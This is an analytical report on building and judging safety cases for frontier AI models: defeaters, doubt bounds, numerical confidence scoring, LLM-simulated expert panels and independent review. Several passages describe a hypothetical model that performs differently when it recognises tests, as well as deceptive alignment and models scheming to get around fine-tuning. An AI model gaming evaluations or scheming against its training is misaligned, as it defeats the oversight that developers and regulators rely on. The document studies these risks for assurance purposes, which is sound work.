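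Goal Structuring Notation has a dialectic extension for drawing objections like this one. The author adds a goal or a piece of evidence that challenges another element of the diagram, and marks that element as defeated if the challenge succeeds. Takai and Kido took a related approach in the commercial tool Astah GSN, building on ideas from Carneades. To show how far up the tree a challenge reaches, Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, labels each claim true, false or unsupported. As soon as anyone attaches a defeater to a claim or to the step beneath it, that claim and every claim above that relies on it become unsupported. The objector does not need to offer any evidence at first.

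The company may be able to refute R2 by showing that M scores no differently on tasks it recognises as tests than on other tasks. Clarissa would then treat the claim as if nobody had attached R2. This comparison stays in the file because a later reviewer is likely to have the same worry.

If M does better on the tasks it does not recognise, R2 is correct and the company has to repair its safety case. It could repeat the testing with new tests that M cannot tell from ordinary use, or withdraw the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of repair from conventional software, where an analyst infers that a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. An unreliable system would also pass that many eventually, if nobody counted the failures along the way. The analyst therefore claims instead that the system met that many demands in a row without failing, and that testers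 observed no failures at any other time. An AI company that reports one clean round of tests should have to say how many rounds came before it.

The last possibility is that M recognises only one task in fifty and the company cannot remove the remaining clues. The company may then estimate the risk, judge it tolerable and record R2 as a residual doubt.

Even a confirmed defeater does not make the claim false, since M may recognise every test and still lack the skills. Likewise, a false subclaim in Clarissa leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false, because the failure of one argument for safety does not prove danger. To show that a claim is false, the objector needs an *exact defeater*, which states the claim's negation. R3, which concludes "not S", could serve as one. The software thus distinguishes a counter-case, which can show only that a claim is unsupported, from a risk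 case, which can show that it is false.

### How much accepted doubt is too much

Bloomfield and Rushby grade doubts by risk, which is likelihood multiplied by consequences. A *significant* doubt is enough on its own to exceed the threshold for concern, so the developer has to deal with it and cannot call it residual. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. *Negligible* doubts stay below the threshold even in large numbers. Minor doubts matter most in practice. For instance, when code-checking software raises an alarm it cannot settle, a person reviews it and may wrongly dismiss it. Each dismissal adds little risk, but hundreds of them could hide several serious faults.

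They also give a simple bound on the chance that a claim C is false. If the subclaims really imply C, the evidence really establishes the lowest claims, and each step really applies in its context, then C is true. So C can be false only if at least one of these conditions fails, and

P(C is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(evidence fails) + P(a step does not apply).

With doubts of 2%, 3% and 1%, the chance that C is false is at most 6%, whether or not the three are independent. A false safety claim does not guarantee an accident, so this is not a 6% chance of disaster. The bound holds only if the developer has identified every residual doubt, since an unnoticed one is missing from the sum. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also discusses contextual doubts, which concern conditions outside the developer's control, and mentions monitoring the safety case after release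 as a way to manage them. For a language model, such a doubt might be that outside programmers will build much better scaffolding.

Multiplying likelihood by consequences is hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. A doubt about it could then never be minor. They suggest that the problem is eased by a principle from British regulation, which requires a developer to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. But if the severity really were infinite, any reduction would be worth any finite cost, and the developer could never stop. The principle works only if someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe. The alternative is to cap its probability directly, as Buhl and colleagues do in their example objective.

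### Deductive steps and fallible knowledge

Rushby now insists that each reasoning step in a finished safety case should be deductive, so that all the doubt is confined to the evidence. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he still described such a case as an inductive argument that cannot provide unequivocal proof, and said that there was no generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. By 2020 he "emphatically" rejected the view that complexity and uncertainty rule out deductive safety arguments. An inductive step, he argues, contains a gap that a defeater can fill, and there is no rule for how large that gap may be.

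As in the bakery example, the author closes the gap by stating the missing assumption as a premise. When engineers argue from a list of hazards, the premise is that the list is complete. The evidence for it is the quality of the hazard analysis, including the method, the diligence of the people who used it and the method's record on earlier systems.

Rushby accepts that evidence is always partial, but he distinguishes two ways it can fall short. Having too few tests is a *graduated* defeater, which the developer can reduce by running more. A *noetic* defeater is something missing or wrong that undermines the whole basis of the evidence, such as the engineers having tested a different version of the software. R1 and R2 are both noetic. A thousand more tests without tools would not answer R1.

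Defenders of defeasible argument reply that safety claims are fallible knowledge, with exceptions that nobody can list in full. Rushby discusses a version of this objection from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless a rigid casing surrounds it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. Carl Hempel thought that such provisos raised a real difficulty about scientific laws, but other philosophers disagreed. Defenders of the defeasible view think it is honest to say that the conclusion normally follows and leave the list of exceptions open. Rushby concedes that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. He still prefers a well-justified assumption to what he calls "the limp veracity of inductive arguments", because an author who claims that the list is complete has to defend that claim.

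Neither side thinks that a safety case makes its conclusion certain. *Understanding* (2026), which relates Assurance 2.0 to the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge, treats the search for defeaters as a way of practising fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs could be wrong. It also points to "felicitous falsehoods", useful but untrue simplifications in the models a safety case relies on. An argument with a false premise is unsound however strict its steps are, so the safety case needs a further, equally fallible claim that the simplification does no harm here.

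Rushby's discipline is valuable where there is evidence that a list is complete. In 2020, he wrote that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software assured to the highest level of the aviation standard. He attributed the Boeing 737 Max crashes to faulty requirements, which the software apparently satisfied. Nobody has a comparable record for tests of dangerous skills in language models. A company can make a valid argument from the premise that its tests cover every skill an attacker needs, but it has almost no evidence for that premise. Rushby himself says that assurance depends on being able to list what might happen, and that machine learning challenges this. For frontier models, the deductive form mostly helps reviewers see where the case is weak.

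The two approaches also suit different situations. Bloomfield and Rushby considered Dung's theory and found no direct use for it, because they do not expect to conclude anything from a case with unresolved defeaters. This is reasonable for a developer who can keep working until no defeaters remain. It is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide within days whether to withdraw a model that millions of people already use. The regulator needs to know which side currently has the stronger argument, and a theory of defeasible argument is at least meant to determine that.

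### Winning the exchange without earning a release

If the reviewer of M withdraws both R2 and R3, all three of the company's arguments are in, so the company wins and S follows.

But nobody has asked whether the tests covered every skill the harm requires, or whether the result will still hold after release. Unasked questions do not appear on an argument graph, so they cannot affect the labelling. The indefeasibility criterion requires the company to raise them itself. If it then finds that no test measured whether M could keep hidden access to a network for several weeks, its claim that M lacks the necessary skills is unsupported. Unless P3 alone is enough to support S, M should stay unreleased, even though the company answered every objection that the reviewer still maintained.

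Adding the premise that the tests covered every necessary skill would have made the argument logically valid without exposing this gap. The safeguard is the requirement to search for objections to that premise.

The same strictness gives more power to a critic who keeps raising doubts, since in Clarissa each doubt leaves a claim unsupported until someone addresses it. Rushby answers that a nearly complete case makes nuisance objections easy to dismiss, because the record already contains the answers. That is plausible for an aircraft whose design changes slowly, but the record is less useful for a model retrained every few months, since an answer about the old version may not hold for the new one.

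A greater difficulty is that the criterion depends on the person applying it. If a case is finished when nobody can imagine a doubt that would change the decision, less imaginative reviewers will finish sooner. The word "credible" also leaves room for judgement, particularly if the developer decides which doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby want the evaluators to end with a signed judgement, called a sentencing statement, declaring that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove their conclusion. This gives evaluators a reason to try to imagine doubts, because others can later hold them to what they wrote, although it doesn't make them more imaginative.

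### How well people and language models find defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby would judge a search for defeaters as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's record and rationale and the diligence of the people using it, not by the number of items found. They suggest some systematic sources of defeaters. Assurance 2.0 permits only five types of argument step, so a tool could list likely faults for each. A reviewer could also attach every unmet objective from a relevant industry standard as a defeater.

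Little evidence exists about what share of the flaws such searches find. Greenwell's two readers mostly marked different errors, which suggests that each missed many. No second team independently reviewed the DeepMind safety case that the external reviewers examined, so nobody can say what share of its weaknesses those reviewers found.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) used language models to search for defeaters automatically and tried the method on two systems. They report that the models efficiently found both known defeaters and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. These results are initial, and two systems are too few to show how the method would do on others. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) applied that model to safety cases written in the notation of eliminative argumentation, on the grounds that existing approaches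 miss some types of weakness. Language models have improved greatly since both studies, so neither is a good guide to what a current model would find.

Measuring success against known defeaters has a basic problem that a stronger model would not remove. A model that reproduces nine-tenths of an expert's list may save the expert some work, but its score does not measure what the expert missed. Unforeseen defeaters are more interesting for that reason, but a person has to check whether each is real. A tool that produces fifty false alarms for every good objection might take more time than it saves.

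### Why the number found does not limit the number missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can estimate how many defeaters remain undiscovered in a safety case in a similar way. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defeaters and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters, so perhaps her 10 are also about half of all the defeaters, which would make the total about 20. Together the two have found 16, which leaves about 4 to find.

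This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Reviewers who have read the same accident reports tend to look in the same places. If neither reviewer thinks to ask how M behaves when it works alongside other AI agents, there could be thirty serious doubts on that subject and the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6. Planting known faults in the document and seeing how many the reviewers catch has the same weakness, because the result applies only to faults like those someone thought to plant.

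A long search that finds no new doubts lowers the chance that there are more of the type these reviewers are good at finding, and adding people with different backgrounds widens the range of doubts the search can find. But it doesn't put an upper limit on how many doubts remain undiscovered, and even a small number may be too many. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a single strong defeater is enough to establish the case against a system, just as an attacker needs only one weakness.

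### The critique by Feakins, Habli and Morgan

Since the number of objections cannot show that a search was good enough, a decision-maker also has to ask who searched and when they began. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases written only for release, arguing by comparison that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test planes did not crash. A safety case assembled at release can easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

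Feakins and colleagues also question why AI researchers use safety cases at all. Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justify the method partly by its use in safety-critical industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record no longer supports what AI researchers are doing if they use the name without the techniques. This is a fair objection to relying on that record, but it does not show that the newer methods fail, because a structured argument about test results may be useful whatever its origins.

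Feakins and colleagues also make a more practical criticism of how researchers define hazards. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides. An engineer would normally record the goal as a hazard first and estimate its severity afterwards. Setting the threshold first can keep early signs of a serious problem out of the record, so reviewers may miss the chance to turn them into defeaters.

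Feakins and colleagues also criticise the suggestion, which they find in work from the UK's AI Security Institute, that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. They think the opposite may be true, since an opaque and powerful system depends more on the people around it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case made a similar complaint. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case research they list had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to how fast the field moves.

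They give an example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they ask for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release, which is broader than a set of test results. But they acknowledge that these are two of many possible hazardous events, so the goal does not follow from the diagram. Rushby would want a premise that no other events matter, and evidence for it.

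The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers choose the shape of a wing knowing what it will do, while developers train a model and then discover much of what it can do by testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to find reasons after the fact to believe that machine-learning systems are safe, because they lack the design that could supply those reasons. Starting earlier would still help with decisions that developers control, such as which data to leave out of training and when to stop a run. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are a step toward this, and they will be more useful if the people writing the documentation record the objections they could not answer as carefully as those they could.

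## Measuring the strength of an argument with numbers

A decision-maker who receives a list of unanswered objections still has to judge how much each should lower their confidence. Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain how confident they are in each claim of a safety case, and many researchers have tried to express such confidence as a number. Some estimate how well a piece of evidence separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Others combine the probabilities of subclaims into a probability for the top-level claim, or score each argument on a graph according to the arguments that support and attack it.

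### How much a failed test shows

Suppose that before any testing, someone thinks M is as likely to have the dangerous skill as to lack it. They estimate that M would fail the tests with probability 0.95 if it lacked the skill and 0.3 if it had it. Once M has failed, the probability that it lacks the skill is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3) = 0.76.

The *likelihood ratio*, 0.95 / 0.3, is about 3.2. Multiplying any other starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who already thought it 80% likely that M lacked the skill (odds of 4 to 1) would end at about 93%.

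The reviewer objects that the tests withheld tools (R1) and that M recognised the rerun (R2). Both are reasons why a model with the skill might still fail. If they raise the probability of such a failure from 0.3 to 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.4 and the probability that M lacks the skill falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7) = 0.58. An undercutting attack thus moves the ratio towards 1 and the probability back towards its starting value. To push the probability below 0.5, the reviewer needs evidence that M has the skill. A finding that is four times as likely if M has the skill than if it doesn't would lower the probability from 0.58 to about 0.25.

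Unlike ASPIC+, this method gives a weak undercutting attack less effect than a strong one. A weak attack might raise the 0.3 only to 0.35, which leaves the probability at 0.73.

A high probability may reflect what someone believed beforehand more than it reflects the evidence. Confirmation measures separate the effect of the evidence from that of the prior belief. The next table applies three of these measures to a claim C (M lacks the skill) and evidence E (M failed the tests), using base-10 logarithms.

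| Measure | Formula | Even odds | Even odds, after R1 and R2 | 95% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)] | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Keynes | log [P(C given E) / P(C)] | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Eells | P(C given E) − P(C) | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The person in the last column ends up 98% sure, but the tests raised that confidence by only three percentage points. Good's measure is the most useful in a dispute because it doesn't depend on prior beliefs, so a company and a reviewer who started with very different beliefs can still agree on it.

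Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example from software testing, with probabilities they say they "plucked from the air". Software that passes its tests is 99.49% likely to be correct, mainly because their assumptions already made it 98.5% likely. Incorrect software would pass the same tests 33% of the time. Adding a check that engineers can properly test the specification lowers this to 13%, but the probability that the software is correct rises only to 99.85%, even though the tests are now much better at catching incorrect software.

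A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose R1 and R2 have lowered the probability that M lacks the skill to 0.58, and M then also fails an outside laboratory's own tests. A model without the skill would fail these tests with probability 0.95. If a skilled model that had failed the company's tests would fail the laboratory's with probability 0.3, the probability that M lacks the skill rises to 0.81. If the laboratory reuses tasks that M recognises, a skilled model might also fail with probability 0.95, and the probability that M lacks the skill stays at 0.58.

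All this depends on estimates such as the 0.3. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 neither describes how experts should arrive at such values nor sets a threshold for sufficient evidence.

### From subclaims to the top-level claim

Suppose a claim depends on ten independent subclaims, each with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Adding up the doubts instead gives a lower bound of 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence as an assumption of both calculations, but only the first requires it.

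The same paper applies both calculations to part of a cyber safety case. The claim is that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. The researchers give these steps illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also assign probabilities to the side-claims. The product is 0.2. The doubts sum to more than 1, so the lower bound is 0. For either method to give 0.95, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 0.993, and they cover only a small part of a full safety case.

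These methods also penalise thoroughness, because every additional claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer both methods, but their 2025 report no longer recommends them for general use. They now choose the formula according to how the subclaims relate. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
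|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All needed, each building on the last | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 0.90 |
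| All address the same concerns, independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

These formulas can give anything from 0.55 to 0.997 for almost the same inputs, so a reviewer should check the choice of formula before arguing about whether a subclaim deserves 0.85 or 0.8. In the shutdown example, each step depends on the one before, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product is exactly right in this case. The low result therefore makes sense, because a plan with three doubtful steps in a row, all of which must succeed, will probably fail.

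Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a weighted average for a claim divided by hazard. This average gives the probability that the system copes with whichever hazard arises. It can be too high for the claim that the system copes with every hazard, because the probability of that claim cannot exceed that of the least certain subclaim, which is 0.8 here.

### Two arguments that fail together

The company has two arguments for S, one from testing and one from the misuse monitor. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, so the second argument removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

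Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and half of that chance comes from the possibility that the red team behind both does not understand real attacks. The chance that both are wrong is then about 5.3%, compared with 1% if the arguments were independent. If the whole 10% came from doubts about the red team, the chance that both are wrong would be 10%, and the second argument would add nothing.

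Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the combined confidence in two arguments can vary when each has a confidence of 49%. It is 74% if the arguments are independent, 49% if they overlap completely, and 98% if they address entirely separate concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby put the assumption of independence in a side-claim, where a reviewer can challenge it.

However, Bloomfield and Rushby's way of counting doubt about that side-claim is questionable. In their example, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis (inspecting code without running it). Bloomfield and Rushby combine these to get 99.5%, then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient, to get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but learning that a second method also found nothing should not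 make the engineers less confident. If the only doubt is whether the methods are independent, the engineers can still use the 95% from testing for the case where the methods are not independent, which gives about 99% overall.

### Scores for arguments on a graph

A gradual semantics gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of labelling it in, out or undecided. The graph has arrows for support as well as attack, and every argument has a base score, which is its strength before anyone considers the others. In DF-QuAD, a gradual semantics that Rago and colleagues published in 2016, the calculation for an argument with base score *b* has three steps:

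1. Combine the strengths of its supporters: *s* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…
2. Combine the strengths of its attackers in the same way to get *a*.
3. If *s* is at least as large as *a*, the strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*). Otherwise it is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).

Suppose S has a base score of 0.5, P3 supports it with a weight of 0.7, and R3 attacks it with a weight of 0.5, the same weights used earlier for proof standards in Carneades. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the strength of S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

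The testing dispute can go on the same graph. If P1, R1, P2 and R2 each have a base score of 0.5, R2 stays at 0.5, P2 falls to 0.25, R1 to about 0.38 and P1 to about 0.31. P1 then raises S from 0.60 to 0.65, even though P1 was out in the grounded labelling. That is reasonable if R1 and R2 are only moderately convincing. But if the tests could not have revealed the skill, P1 should add nothing to S. DF-QuAD reduces an unsupported argument to zero only when an attacker has a strength of 1.

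An analyst can use the scores to see which objections matter most. On these base scores, if the reviewer withdrew R2 (whether M recognised the rerun), S would rise only from 0.65 to 0.66, but withdrawing R3 (the predecessor's incident) would raise it to 0.90.

Repeating an argument distorts the result. If the analyst takes the simple graph with only P3 and R3 and enters P3 twice in different words, the combined support rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and S rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. The formula cannot represent a weakness shared by two supporters, so it exaggerates the value of a second argument, just as assuming independence does for probabilities.

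A strength of 0.6 is more safely read as an argument's overall "persuasiveness" or "acceptability", which is how *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) describes the score from a closely related formula. It does not mean a 60% chance that the risk from M is acceptable. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) lists several alternatives to DF-QuAD, including one called quadratic energy. For the simple graph, quadratic energy gives S a strength of 0.52 instead of 0.60. If a rule required a score of 0.55, S would therefore pass under DF-QuAD and fail under quadratic energy, and no fact about M determines which formula is correct.

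The base scores are also open to dispute. According to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), researchers have taken them from experts, fixed criteria and users' votes, or have started with arbitrary scores and lowered them for arguments that users like less. Votes are poor evidence of whether a monitor blocks attacks, though they may suit a town choosing between designs for a park.

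### Language models that argue and score

Researchers have recently combined these formulas with language models. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD to check models' summaries of debates, and *PeerArg* (2024) uses it in reviewing scientific papers. In ArgLLM, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and estimates their base scores. A gradual semantics then calculates the claim's strength.

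Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLM, which writes out arguments and scores them by formula, on six collections of debates. It had to predict outcomes, such as which side won or whether the US Supreme Court ruled for the petitioner. ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two. The language model did better when asked directly, and was right 74.4% of the time.

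Han and colleagues' own version, which writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate, reached 78.4% accuracy. But it takes the claim's base score from a second model's direct answer, and that model alone was right 77.0% of the time. The argument graph therefore added 1.4 percentage points, of which the second layer of arguments contributed less than 0.1. The researchers conclude that the method has to suit the task.

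Another limitation is that these experiments measure how well a system predicts who wins a debate, while a safety decision depends on whether the claims are true. A debater can win with a false claim, so a system that predicts winners well might favour whichever side writes the more persuasive safety document.

### A panel of fifty simulated experts

Someone also has to supply the probabilities for a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Its experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which shared 40 roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average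 weighted towards the copies whose answers changed least.

The researchers first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had been posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It also seemed more likely to be wrong on questions where the copies disagreed more, although the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

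The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues would hold up. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including those for the concerns that developers have reasons not to shut a system down, that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and that evaluators may bias the tasks under pressure. The estimate for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples), was 19%. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

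The consistency that the researchers present as an advantage doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people with different experience. The researchers set the model to give unusually varied answers, which adds randomness but no new knowledge. A stronger model might estimate better, but fifty copies of it would still share its mistakes.

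The Metaculus test is also a limited guide to how the panel handles defeaters. Each forecasting question had a definite answer that the researchers could check, but "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" does not specify which evaluators or how much bias, so nobody could later check whether 66% was a good estimate. Seven very different doubts received nearly the same probability, which suggests the panel responded more to their general plausibility than to evidence about each one. The researchers expect a mixed panel of people and models would do better.

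### Testing the methods on awkward cases

Inventors of these methods often support them with one example that gives a sensible answer. In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for examples that give implausible answers. They found twelve methods, reproduced the original worked example where they could, and then changed it slightly. Nine of the twelve gave implausible results. The other three did not really pass the test, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had one that did not suit the purpose.

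One method rates how sufficient the evidence is for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a safety case with 21 hazards, and the claim that engineers had dealt with all of them scored 0.80. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards offset it. They then merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or how engineers had dealt with its dangers, and the score dropped to 0.08. An engineer could therefore make the same system look safe or unsafe by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

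In another method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Nobody who distrusted the list that much would be 86% confident that the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim true and every step sound. Reviewers would already have rejected a case with worthless evidence for one hazard. This rules out the extreme examples but not milder ones. Suppose reviewers accept twenty subclaims, with 99% confidence in nineteen of them and 70% in the other. The average is about 98%, but the chance that all twenty are true is at most 70%. The reply also depends on how sure reviewers must be before they count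 a claim as true.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the twelve methods gives trustworthy answers in practice. In one team's experiment with 31 master's students, a student's two ratings of the same argument typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale. In another team's survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure whether it did.

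Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method of scoring arguments. Different people should get similar scores for the same argument, two acceptable arguments for the same system should score about the same, and systems whose arguments score higher should have fewer accidents. AI companies could run the first two tests now, by asking several teams to score the same safety case and by comparing the scores of cases that different teams write for the same model. The third would take much longer, because serious accidents are rare and a model may be obsolete before it has a useful accident record.

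### When numbers help

Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

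Numbers help most when they show exactly where two sides disagree. If the company thinks a skilled model would fail its tests 30% of the time and the reviewer thinks 70%, they can stop arguing about whether the tests are "robust" and design an experiment to measure the rate. Numbers also let a reviewer check for contradictions. A company cannot be 97% confident in a conclusion that requires ten subclaims to be true if it is 90% confident in one of them.

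Consistent numbers can still be inaccurate, because a company can invent them. This is a good reason for practitioners' scepticism. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to publish point estimates. A range is more honest and often still useful. With prior probabilities from 50% to 80% and failure rates for a skilled model from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability that M lacks the skill lies between 58% and 93%. This range does not prove that M is safe, but the calculation shows that the spread comes from the assumed prior and failure rate.

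Another calculation from Bloomfield and Rushby matters whatever level of risk a regulator accepts. If *p* is the probability that a safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

*p* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose a company argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, the threshold in the example by Buhl and colleagues. The company is 95% confident in its argument, and if the argument is wrong, the chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, roughly 500 times the threshold. The one in a thousand is a guess, but even if the true figure were ten times lower, the overall risk would still be about 50 times the threshold.

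## Making the opposing case and checking very large arguments

A label or probability cannot reflect an objection that nobody has raised, and the number of objections found puts no upper limit on how many remain. It therefore matters a great deal who looks for objections, what they can see, and what they gain by finding one.

### Why the developer should not be the only author

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes the main danger as confirmation bias: people who set out to show that a system is safe look mostly for evidence that it is, and tend to read doubtful evidence as favourable. She proposes that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Suppose an analyst at the company has to establish that M lacks a skill. M fails forty tasks, but in three of them it completes every step except the last. The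 analyst records forty failures, while someone trying to show that M has the skill would start by examining those three.

Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod found a similar bias across several organisations. The aircraft had flown for about thirty years, so the people preparing its safety case assumed it was safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, left many hazards unresolved. According to Haddon-Cave, the independent adviser, QinetiQ, then supported the work without having read the reports. Independent approval adds little assurance if the adviser can give it without looking for faults.

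A team hired to write the opposing case cannot do that as easily, because an empty document would be an obvious failure. The team will have its own confirmation bias and may read harmless oddities in M's transcripts as signs of danger, so the arrangement needs a judge who belongs to neither side. The opposing team should include people from outside the AI industry, such as those who defend hospital networks or power grids, so that the two teams do not start from the same assumptions.

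### Paying, admitting and hearing the other side

Clymer and colleagues point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of how to run the hearing. Outside experts sit on these committees, and members of the public and other organisations can often take part. Discussion that involves no sensitive intellectual property goes on the public record, and the committee members vote. The vote is only advisory, but if the FDA goes against a lopsided vote, it has to do so in public. Clymer and colleagues do not endorse every detail of the FDA's procedure, and it fits AI badly in one respect, because a developer may retrain a model between the hearing and deployment, whereas a drug stays the same between the meeting and its sale.

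Funding the opposing case is harder to arrange, because the developer can afford to pay for it but has an obvious interest in keeping it mild. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should do this work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove the conflict of interest but limit how much they can do. A regulator could charge the developer a fee and choose the team itself, so the developer could not pick a gentle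 critic or drop a harsh one.

Access determines what kind of opposing case the team can write. The reviewer of M needs the company's transcripts to support R2, and a risk case may require access to the model without its safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove some material, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's access as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level have less access but may also publish without permission, while those at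 the lowest level conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He says banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people with access to everything an employee could read will miss some of it. Krell sells security services, but he is right about the numbers. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

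Somebody must also have the power to request an opposing case. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

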